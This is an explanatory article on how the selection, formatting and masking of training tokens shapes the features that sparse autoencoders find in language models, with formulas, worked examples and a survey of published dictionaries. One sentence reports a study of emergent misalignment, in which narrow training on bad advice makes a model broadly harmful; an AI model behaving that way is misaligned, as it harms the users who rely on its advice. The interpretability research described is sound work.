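# How the choice of training tokens shapes the features that sparse dictionaries find in language models

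## What is a sparse dictionary trained on, and where are tokens chosen?

A sparse dictionary is a set of learned directions, a few of which add up to an approximation of a language model's internal state at one token. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train on the model's internal activity to break it into parts that a person can interpret. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from the hypothesis that a layer represents more features (properties of the text or of the model's state) than it has dimensions, and trained sparse dictionaries to separate them.

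A sparse dictionary is trained on a large set of vectors that researchers record while a language model processes text. Token selection means choosing which text to use, how to format and cut it, and which of the resulting vectors to keep.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one layer for one token position is an activation. As Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each activation is one input to the autoencoder, so an article of 1,000 tokens supplies up to 1,000 training examples at each layer.

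An activation holds more than its own token, because layers contain attention heads, which copy information between positions. Attention is the only route by which tokens affect one another, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, point out. In simplified form, a head adds to position $i$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The condition $j \le i$ means that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones.

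Much of this attention goes to tokens with little meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. The usual sink is the first token, often a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence (BOS). Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to BOS. They suggest that when a head has no useful information to move, it can attend to BOS and so leave the other tokens nearly unchanged. Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, also tend to occur at sinks. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), these activations can distort both a dictionary and the scores that researchers give it.

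### The autoencoder and its loss

The classic design has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation $x$ goes in and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ comes out:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

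The vector $z$ has one entry per latent, usually many more than the $d$ dimensions of $x$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of $z$ is that latent's strength on this token.

With so many latents, perfect reconstruction would be easy and uninformative, so the training needs a rule that keeps most of $z$ at zero. The older rule is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the latents:

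$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks every strength toward zero, including those of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoided this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the rest. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source training library, labels both the penalty and TopK legacy. It recommends BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, or JumpReLU, which zeroes each latent below a learned threshold.

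Whatever the rule, training minimises the average loss over a collection of activations. Write $x_{s,t}$ for the activation at position $t$ of sequence $s$, and let $m_{s,t}$ be 1 if the experimenter keeps that position and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{\sum_{s,t} m_{s,t}\, \mathcal{L}(x_{s,t})}{\sum_{s,t} m_{s,t}} .$$

The numbers $m_{s,t}$ are the training mask. The other decisions about tokens enter through the vectors $x_{s,t}$ themselves.

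### One chat on its way into a dictionary

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to formatting text for chat models, contains a short chat. A user writes "Hi there!", the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!", and the user asks "Can I ask a question?"

**Choosing documents.** The chat can affect the dictionary only if it is in the corpus, and many corpora contain few chats or none. Delisle and Tan, for example, used Wikipedia text. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models on pretraining text, then fine-tuned copies on chats. The user prompts came from open datasets and the replies from the Gemma models. How much the corpus matters is open to dispute. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another open-source library, says that swapping one pretraining corpus for another often has little effect.

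A chat model processes a single sequence of tokens, so software has to write the structure of the chat into that sequence. In this example's format, each message gets an opening marker, the speaker's role, a line break, the text, a closing marker and another line break. The tokens added around the text are called chat-template tokens. If each word, punctuation mark, marker, role name and line break counts as one token, the three messages contain 14 text tokens and 15 template tokens. The experimenter can also end the sequence with an assistant header, the opening marker and role name that come before a reply. The header and its line break add 3 template tokens, so 18 of the 32 tokens are now template. Formats differ even between chat models built on the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make a model perform much worse. A dictionary trained on badly formatted chats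 would therefore learn from a model that isn't working normally.

**Padding, packing and cutting.** Training pipelines usually work with sequences of a fixed length. Some give each document its own sequence and fill the rest with padding. At a length of 128, our 32 tokens would need 96 tokens of padding. Others use packing, which joins unrelated documents until the sequence is full. Tokens in the chat can then attend to whatever document came before it, unless the experimenter blocks attention across document boundaries. Sequence lengths also vary. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens, while the ready-made datasets in the SAELens guide range from 128 to 8,192. A cut can also fall in the middle of a chat and separate a reply from its question, which is why *Breaking the Block*, a method for chat models, keeps each conversation continuous.

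The experimenter picks a layer, runs the model with its weights frozen, and records the activation vector at every position. The chat yields 32 vectors per layer, plus one for each padding token.

The experimenter next applies a training mask, which selects which of these vectors the dictionary will learn from. Delisle and Tan dropped the padding. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes dropping the first position of every packed sequence, so that 2,048 tokens yield 2,047 activations. Someone interested only in the content of messages might drop all 18 template tokens and keep 14 vectors. An experimenter can also drop nothing. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines its training set as the activations at all positions from 1 to 128 of sequences cut or padded to that length, which, read literally, includes the padding.

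Neighbouring activations from one document resemble each other, and a batch full of them can hurt training. SAELens therefore offers a mixing buffer that fills with activations, shuffles them, releases half as training batches, then refills and repeats. Each batch then mixes activations from many contexts, and the autoencoder receives each vector without its position or neighbours.

**Training.** The last choice is how many different activations to collect and how often to reuse them. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each on 5 million tokens of text, so they used each activation about sixteen times. Such reuse seems to do little harm. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations, and that after a fairly short initial phase, replaying a buffer of stored activations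 works about as well as collecting new ones.

### Masking a token is different from removing it

A training mask is applied after the model has computed its activations, so it doesn't change them. If the experimenter masks BOS, every other token has still attended to BOS, but the dictionary gets no training examples from the BOS position.

Removing BOS from the input changes the computation. Suppose that, at some position, a head puts 80% of its attention on BOS. Without BOS, the remaining weights must add up to 1, so each grows fivefold if the underlying attention scores stay the same. The head then adds a different update at that position, which changes the input to later layers.

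The damage from removing BOS depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters. In a model that always had BOS in first place during training, removing it raised the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without a fixed BOS, the loss barely changed, from 2.69 to 2.70. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest rise in Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.66 to 2.79, because a new sink forms within two layers at whichever token now comes first. In Mistral 7B, the sink almost vanished and the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. With a mask, the loss would not change in any of these models.

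The effect of masking a token also depends on its position in the sequence. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token can attend only to itself, so other tokens never update it through attention, although every later token can draw on it. If the first token is always BOS, its activation at a given layer is therefore the same vector in every sequence, and masking it withholds many copies of one example. An assistant header comes after the user's whole message, so its activation can differ from chat to chat and can carry information about the request. Masking the header withholds all of these varied activations. Some of the same information may still reach the dictionary through later tokens that attend to the header, but the header's own activation does not.

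### Training positions and later use

The encoder's formula has no term for a token's position or type. It accepts any vector of $d$ numbers, so a researcher can apply a dictionary trained without assistant headers to the activation at an assistant header and get a list of active latents. Those latents may not describe the activation well, since training never penalised errors on assistant headers.

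Researchers also do the reverse and use a dictionary on only some of the positions a model produces. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) runs an existing dictionary for Llama 3 8B on new sentences and keeps only the first piece of each word that the tokenizer has split, because averaging over all the pieces might dilute the signal. This selection doesn't change the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues likewise left out padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence when they computed their evaluation scores, but we can't tell from this alone whether those tokens were in the training data.

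### L0, FVU and splice loss

Three measures recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2} .$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and always guessing the mean scores 1. Here is a made-up case with four positions and activations of only two numbers:

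| Position | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (2, 4) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | 0 | 3 |

L0 is $(1+2+2+3)/4 = 2$. The mean activation is (3, 3), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 5 from it. The average squared error is 0.5, so FVU is $0.5/5 = 0.10$. Leaving position 1 out of the evaluation raises FVU to 0.15 and L0 to about 2.33, although the dictionary is the same. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed on the same kinds of positions.

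Splice loss measures how much the reconstruction error worsens the model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and records the rise in the model's loss. If the loss goes from 2.70 to 2.95, the splice loss is 0.25. Because this number is hard to judge in isolation, some researchers compare it with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero, and report the percentage of that rise that the dictionary avoids. But zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even poor dictionaries score well. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

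When splicing, the experimenter must also decide what to do at positions that the training mask left out. Replacing the activation at an attention sink with a poor reconstruction can disrupt the model's computation at every later token that attends to the sink. Keeping the original activation there avoids this, but the score then covers only the replaced positions.

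## Which tokens do published dictionaries keep and leave out?

Training a full set of dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of computing power and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3 and stored over 20 million gigabytes of activations. Researchers outside large companies therefore tend to download finished dictionaries, whose training tokens someone else selected.

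### Eight sets of dictionaries

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained early dictionaries on a single-layer language model for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023. Gao and colleagues' dictionaries for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 followed in 2024, as did Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The newer sets cover more recent models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a dictionary on GPT-4o to study how narrow training on bad advice can make a model broadly harmful. Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Delisle and Tan released much smaller research dictionaries whose token selection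 is unusually well documented.

In the table, "not stated" means that the makers' description of their training setup doesn't give the detail.

| Release | Model | Text | Sequence length | Formatting | Positions left out | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | The Pile | Not stated | Not stated | All but 250 sampled tokens per context | Not stated |
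| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 series | Not stated | 64 | Not stated | Not stated | Each activation centred and scaled to length 1 |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Not stated (1,024 in evaluation) | Not stated | BOS, EOS, padding | One fixed scale per dictionary |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | Up to 1,024 | BOS before each document | BOS, EOS | One fixed scale per dictionary |
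| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o base | Pretraining documents | 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Pretraining text; chats added for chat models | Not stated (1,024 in evaluation) | Chat template not stated | As in Gemma Scope, by reference | One fixed scale per dictionary |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | In-house pretraining data | Not stated | Not stated | Activations with extreme norms; cutoff not stated | Not stated |
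| Delisle and Tan, 2026 | Ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B | WikiText-103 | Up to 128 | One text entry per sequence | Padding only | Mean activation subtracted |

The Gemma Scope 2 entry is an inference. McDougall and colleagues describe their training in detail only where it differs from Gemma Scope, and they mention no new rule about positions, so they presumably dropped BOS, EOS and padding again.

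The paper names OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M as its sources of user prompts but doesn't discuss chat-template tokens, so it is unclear whether its chat dictionaries keep them. In many chat models, the token that closes a turn also makes the software stop generating, so a rule that excludes end-of-sequence tokens might or might not exclude it, depending on the code.

*Qwen-Scope* covers six base models and one chat model, Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen team trained all the dictionaries on pretraining data. Unless that data contains chats in Qwen's own format, the training data for the chat model's dictionaries included no assistant headers.

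Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million contexts, sampled 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations together. They trained on just over 8 billion of these, using each once. This sampling limits how much any one document contributes, but it doesn't favor or exclude any type of token, so the sample could include BOS if the contexts did.

### Options and defaults in training code

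Anyone who trains a dictionary with an open-source library inherits its defaults. SAELens can exclude all of the tokenizer's special tokens or a list of tokens the user supplies, but this option is off by default. It also puts BOS in front of the text by default. Turning that off removes BOS from the model's input, the more drastic change described in the previous section.

The dictionary_learning library drops padding automatically. It also has separate options to remove BOS activations and activations whose norm (vector length) is too large, both off by default.

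These defaults can put many copies of one vector into the training data. The sample run in the SAELens guide uses about 123 million activations from sequences of 256 tokens. If every sequence in such a run began with BOS, about 480,000 of the training examples would be copies of the same vector.

The options also differ in which tokens they catch:

- **Excluding special tokens** works from a list of token types. The short chat in the previous section had 18 template tokens, made up of 7 markers, 4 role names and 7 line breaks. Many chat tokenizers register the markers as special tokens, and with such a tokenizer this option would drop the 7 markers and keep the other 11. The dictionary would then learn from the role name and line break in the assistant header but not from the marker that opens it.
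- **Removing BOS** does nothing if the model runs without BOS. Some other token may then become the attention sink, and its activation stays in the training data.
- **Filtering by norm** ignores the token's type. The code computes the norm $\lVert x \rVert_2$ of each activation, finds the median, and drops every activation for which

$$\lVert x \rVert_2 > c \cdot \text{median norm},$$

where $c$ is the cutoff that the experimenter chose. This can catch a sink wherever it appears. But the same token may pass in one context and fail in another, so nobody can list the excluded tokens without running the model.

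SAELens doesn't rescale activations by default either. Its guide recommends a single scaling factor based on the average norm for people who want to match Anthropic's setup.

### The reasons that authors give

Lieberum and colleagues give no reason for leaving out BOS, EOS and padding. Padding contains no text and BOS adds only copies of one vector, which could justify excluding those two. But the paper doesn't compare dictionaries trained with and without these tokens, so the rule rests on convention. Lieberum and colleagues also shuffled activations in buckets of about a million and guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but said they had not checked this systematically.

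The Qwen team filtered out activations with extreme norms "to stabilize the reconstruction objective", citing earlier work by Marks and colleagues. They noted that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. They don't report results without the filter.

The reason makes sense arithmetically. Suppose that one token in a sequence of 1,024 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, and that the dictionary's error on every activation is the same fraction of its length. Squared error grows with the square of length, so the long activation contributes

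$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1{,}023} \approx 91\%$$

of the total error. Training would then work mostly on one position. A fixed scale, as in Gemma Scope, doesn't change this percentage, because it shrinks every activation by the same factor. Scaling each activation to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did, cuts the share to about 0.1%. A norm filter is therefore less necessary for dictionaries like theirs, although BOS can still take up training examples.

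Normalization also affects the scores. Delisle and Tan compared the ordinary FVU of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries with the FVU after removing the direction in which activations vary most, which massive activations often dominate. Removing that direction multiplied the FVU by 10.9 in the original activation space, but by only 1.03 in the normalized space. For the same dictionary, the ordinary FVU therefore greatly understated the error in the original space but was nearly right in the normalized one.

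Delisle and Tan also tried to fill in the missing cutoff for *Qwen-Scope*. They tested cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the released dictionaries, and each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they examined. Evidently few activations at those layers have norms between 5 and 20 times the median, so the missing cutoff probably matters little there. The test doesn't show what the filter removed at later layers. Because it used finished dictionaries, it also can't show which features the Qwen team would have found without filtering.

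*Towards Monosemanticity* justifies its sampling rule from experience. The authors wanted each batch to mix many contexts, and they found that not repeating data was important for good results. They also list too many tokens per context among the causes of dead latents, which are latents that stop responding to anything. They say they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for their modifications instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that change one choice at a time) because they introduced them at different periods of the research.

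Authors often explain their choice of text more fully than their choice of positions, and the following reasons for choosing a text don't settle whether to keep BOS or a turn marker. Wang and colleagues used pretraining documents because they hypothesized that the representations that matter for generalization form during pretraining. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries for Qwen3 chat models. It gives reproducibility as the reason for training them on FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset. McDougall and colleagues started their chat dictionaries from ones trained on pretraining text. This choice has experimental support, because earlier work at DeepMind had found that moving a dictionary from pretraining text to chat usually doesn't require relearning a large share of the latents.

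### What a downloader cannot find out

Some of the missing details would be easy to publish, such as a cutoff, a sequence length or an example of a formatted chat. The training text is often harder to get. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares five open releases and lists the training data of three of them, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope*, as proprietary. Even with a complete description of the mask, an outsider can't rebuild those datasets to count how often a given kind of token occurred.

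This matters most when people use a dictionary on text unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on documents from GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to chats with post-trained versions of GPT-4o. To measure how fine-tuning had changed each latent, they averaged its strength over the chat's tokens, excluding the system message. They describe no other exclusion, so the average may include template tokens that were rare or absent in the training data. The Qwen team compares benchmarks by which latents are active on the last token of each sample. If someone repeats this with chat-formatted prompts, the last token may belong to the assistant header, and *Qwen-Scope*'s documentation doesn't indicate how well the dictionary reconstructs activations there.

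A failed search is even harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher looks for a latent that activates at the assistant header when the model is about to refuse a request, and finds none. The model may not represent the refusal at that position, or the dictionary may never have been trained on such positions. Without knowing the training mask, the researcher can't tell which explanation is right.

Missing normalization details can also lead users to run a dictionary incorrectly. Lieberum and colleagues built the normalization scale into the released weights, so users can feed Gemma Scope raw activations. With the dictionaries from Gao and colleagues, the user has to centre and scale each activation first, as in training, or the list of active latents may be wrong.

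Dictionaries trained with SAELens can be better documented than those described only in a paper, because the ones uploaded to Hugging Face come with a configuration file that lists the training settings. A downloader can check this file to see whether the run excluded special tokens. For other dictionaries, the downloader can run the model on some text and compute the reconstruction error separately for BOS, turn markers, role names and ordinary words. A much larger error at turn markers would be a good reason to distrust the latents there. A small error is weaker evidence that training included turn markers, since a dictionary may reconstruct a kind of token it never saw if that token's activations resemble those of other tokens.

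## Why would the choice of tokens change the features found?

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and only a few of them can be active on any one token, so in practice it always leaves some error when reconstructing activations. The mix of tokens in the training set determines where an error adds least to the training loss. If a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, the choice of training tokens might hardly matter, because one dictionary could suit them all.

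### The loss as a weighted average

Sort the activations that the experimenter keeps into classes, such as BOS, chat-template tokens and ordinary words. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of the training set in class $c$, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the average loss on that class. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{L}_c , \qquad \sum_c \pi_c = 1 .$$

A training mask sets the share $\pi_c$ to zero for each class it drops and scales up the other shares. Changing the documents also changes the shares, and it can change the activations within a class, since the same word may have a different activation in a chat than in an encyclopedia.

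Errors on a class with a small share are cheap. Suppose that template tokens make up 0.5% of the training set, and measure loss on a scale where 1 means that the dictionary reconstructs nothing. A dictionary with a loss of 0.1 on every class has an average of 0.1. If it fails completely on template tokens, the average is

$$0.995 \times 0.1 + 0.005 \times 1 = 0.1045 .$$

Someone who looked only at the overall score would probably not notice the difference.

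### When is a latent worth having?

The same reasoning works for single features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat dictionary training as a problem of allocating latents. They write the average loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of training tokens on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents that the dictionary devotes to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on those tokens. In their simplest case every feature is either on or off, always with the same strength, and one latent reconstructs it fully. The best dictionary with $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most frequent features and nothing else.

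Features differ in strength too, so let $\Delta_i$ be the loss that a latent for feature $i$ saves on each token where the feature is present, after subtracting any sparsity penalty that the latent adds. Averaged over the training set, the latent saves $p_i \Delta_i$. Now suppose that the dictionary is full and that its least useful latent saves $\tau$. Swapping that latent for one that represents feature $i$ changes the average loss by $\tau - p_i \Delta_i$, so the swap helps exactly when

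$$p_i \Delta_i > \tau .$$

Token selection enters through the frequency, which is itself a weighted average:

$$p_i = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_{i \mid c},$$

where $p_{i \mid c}$ is the feature's frequency within class $c$. It also moves $\tau$, because the savings of all the other latents depend on the same shares. Strength matters a great deal here. An unreconstructed feature of strength $s$ adds about $s^2$ to the squared error, so a feature ten times as strong as another can be a hundred times as rare and still save as much.

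This rule of thumb depends on some strong simplifications. Michaud and colleagues assume that features point in perpendicular directions and that each latent represents only one feature, though they acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions. The rule also assumes that one latent is enough to represent a feature. Some features vary continuously, as points on a circle do, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by adding narrow latents that each cover a small part of such a feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a very common feature of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. They couldn't establish whether real dictionaries behave this way.

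The argument also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The inequality describes the best available dictionary, and training may produce a different one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with artificial activations made from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. None of the 200 trained dictionaries recovered all the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their density of active latents was 10 to 28 times the true density, and most of their directions were far from the real ones. These dictionaries used the older L1 penalty, so newer kinds may do better.

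### A signal on five tokens

Suppose that a chat model represents "this request is harmful" as a direction that appears on 5 template tokens and nowhere else. Each chat has 1,000 tokens, and 2% of the chats are harmful. If the experimenter keeps every position, the signal is on

$$0.02 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of the training tokens. The table compares this with two other selections, taking the saving per token as $\Delta = 1$.

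| Positions kept | Training tokens per chat | Tokens with the signal | Average saving from a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Only the 5 template tokens | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| All except those 5 | 995 | None | 0 |

If the least useful latent in the all-positions dictionary saves 0.0003, the dictionary won't include a latent for the harm signal, whose average saving would have to be three times as large. Training on the five positions alone multiplies that saving by 200, but it also changes the cutoff. A latent for the word "river" in a user's message now saves nothing, while latents for anything that varies across template tokens, such as the language or topic of the chat, save much more. A harm latent has to save more than those to be included.

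Mixing in other text, by contrast, makes the signal rarer. If chats supply only 1% of the training tokens and web pages supply the rest, the signal falls to 1 token in a million.

Keeping only five positions per chat makes the signal a larger share of the training data without adding any examples of it. A million chats contain 100,000 activations with the signal whether the experimenter trains on all one billion tokens or only on the 5 million template tokens. But a batch of 4,096 activations contains the signal about 0.4 times on average in the first case and about 82 times in the second.

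A feature's frequency affects how fast it is learned as well as the final optimum. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that under plain gradient descent, the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. At that rate, a dictionary would learn our signal 200 times more slowly from the full set than from the five-position set. Adam, the optimizer used to train many common dictionaries, reduces this gap. In their simplified analysis, the lower bound on the gap falls to roughly the square root of the frequency ratio, which here would be a factor of about 14.

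Vafaii and colleagues also built a method, BeFOND, whose updates compensate for rarity. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than every method they compared it with. So some of the disadvantage of rare features comes from how people train dictionaries, and a better method could reduce it. No optimizer can help when the signal never occurs, as in the last row of the table.

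### Frequency and the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence for the frequency argument comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. They checked which concepts had their own latent, testing 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they ran a short prompt containing its name, took the five strongest latents on the last token, and had Claude write explanations of them. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

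Templeton and colleagues found that concepts common in the text nearly always had a latent, while rare ones mostly didn't. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live (not dead) latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that frequency was a little under 1 in 12 million tokens. When the researchers plotted the chance of having a latent against concept frequency and rescaled by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

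By this relation, if the harm signal occurs on 1 token in 10,000, a dictionary with 10,000 live latents would have about an even chance of including it. Many published dictionaries are at least that large. If the signal occurs on 1 token in a million, the dictionary would need about a million live latents for the same chance. But the relation comes from concepts with one-word names, and including a faint signal on a few template tokens could reduce reconstruction error much less per occurrence than including one of those concepts would.

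Templeton and colleagues also point out a confound in the study. They trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in the dictionaries' training data was also rare in the model's, and the model may have represented it only weakly. The result therefore can't distinguish a small $p_i$ from a small $\Delta_i$. Distinguishing them would take an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the dictionary's training tokens.

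A more recent result is consistent with the frequency argument, although the paper reporting it describes a "Goldilocks zone" of medium frequency. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that respond to a single token at the first layer of GPT-2 small. Of these, 66.5% match tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 5.7% match the 1,000 most common tokens. However, the middle range contains nine times as many tokens as the top one. Per thousand tokens, the middle range has 7.4% of the single-token latents, the most common tokens have 5.7%, and the roughly 40,000 rarer tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary have only 0.7%. The share per thousand tokens therefore drops sharply for rare tokens and is at most modestly lower for very common ones.

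### Common tokens in GPT-2 dictionaries

If frequent features get latents first, common words and phrases should take up much of a dictionary. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also found that when they cut a text down to its last three tokens, the activations in GPT-2 small stayed similar to those from the full text. A common phrase therefore supplies many nearly identical activations, and a latent that reconstructs them greatly reduces the total error.

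Dooms and Wilhelm then examined RES-JB, a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, at layer 8 of the model's 12. They ran single tokens through the model, each preceded only by the beginning-of-sequence token, and about 76% of the latents activated on at least one. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some latents in both groups. A minority of latents activated on none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those latents tended to have more interesting meanings.

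Their remedy leaves the training tokens alone and changes the autoencoder. They add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the reconstruction at a position with token $t$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b + W_{\text{lookup}}(t) .$$

The table supplies whatever is typical of the token, so the latents only need to account for the difference that context makes. This lowers $\Delta_i$ in the inequality for every latent that merely detects a token, which frees latents for other features.

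The new dictionaries matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token. On Pythia 1.4B, a larger model, the table cut the relative rise in prediction loss from 0.076 to 0.045 at layer 12 and from 0.155 to 0.121 at layer 20, though both kinds of dictionary were trained on only 70 million tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 latents from each dictionary, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK dictionaries, though they acknowledge that 20 latents is a small sample.

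The table has drawbacks. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* reports up to twice as many dead latents as in the TopK baseline. It also addresses the objection that a very wide dictionary has enough latents to use some for tokens. Its reply is that most researchers were still using dictionaries of about 25,000 latents, but this is weaker now that dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of latents are free to download. It is also unclear how much the table would help with template tokens. An entry for a turn marker could capture what all turn markers have in common and leave the latents free to represent how one chat differs from another, but an entry for a line break would have to serve both chats and ordinary prose.

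### What happens to a feature that doesn't earn a latent

A feature that fails the test $p_i \Delta_i > \tau$ may have no latent. The part of the activation that carries it then becomes part of the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

The feature may instead get **a share in a coarser latent**. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, analysed this for models that embed images and text in one space. They found that the same object category has different directions in the two media, with an average separation of roughly 60 degrees. A dictionary with enough latents can give each direction its own. With too few, they proved, some directions must share a latent, and the best shared direction $w$ is the one that maximises

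$$\sum_i a_i\, (w \cdot \phi_i)^2 ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its average squared strength when present. Their theorem takes all features to be equally frequent. If they aren't, the same derivation multiplies $a_i$ by the frequency $p_i$.

If one latent has to represent two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, one for ordinary words and one for template tokens, its best direction depends on their weights. When the ordinary feature has nine times the weight, the best latent lies 3 degrees from the ordinary direction and 57 degrees from the template one, and it captures only about 30% of the template feature's squared strength. With equal weights, it would lie halfway between them and capture 75% of each. The choice of tokens can therefore change a latent's direction without changing the number of latents. In tests on artificial data, Lee and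 colleagues avoided the collapse by training two half-size dictionaries, one per medium. When the directions were identical, however, a single shared dictionary did better because the separate ones had to learn everything twice.

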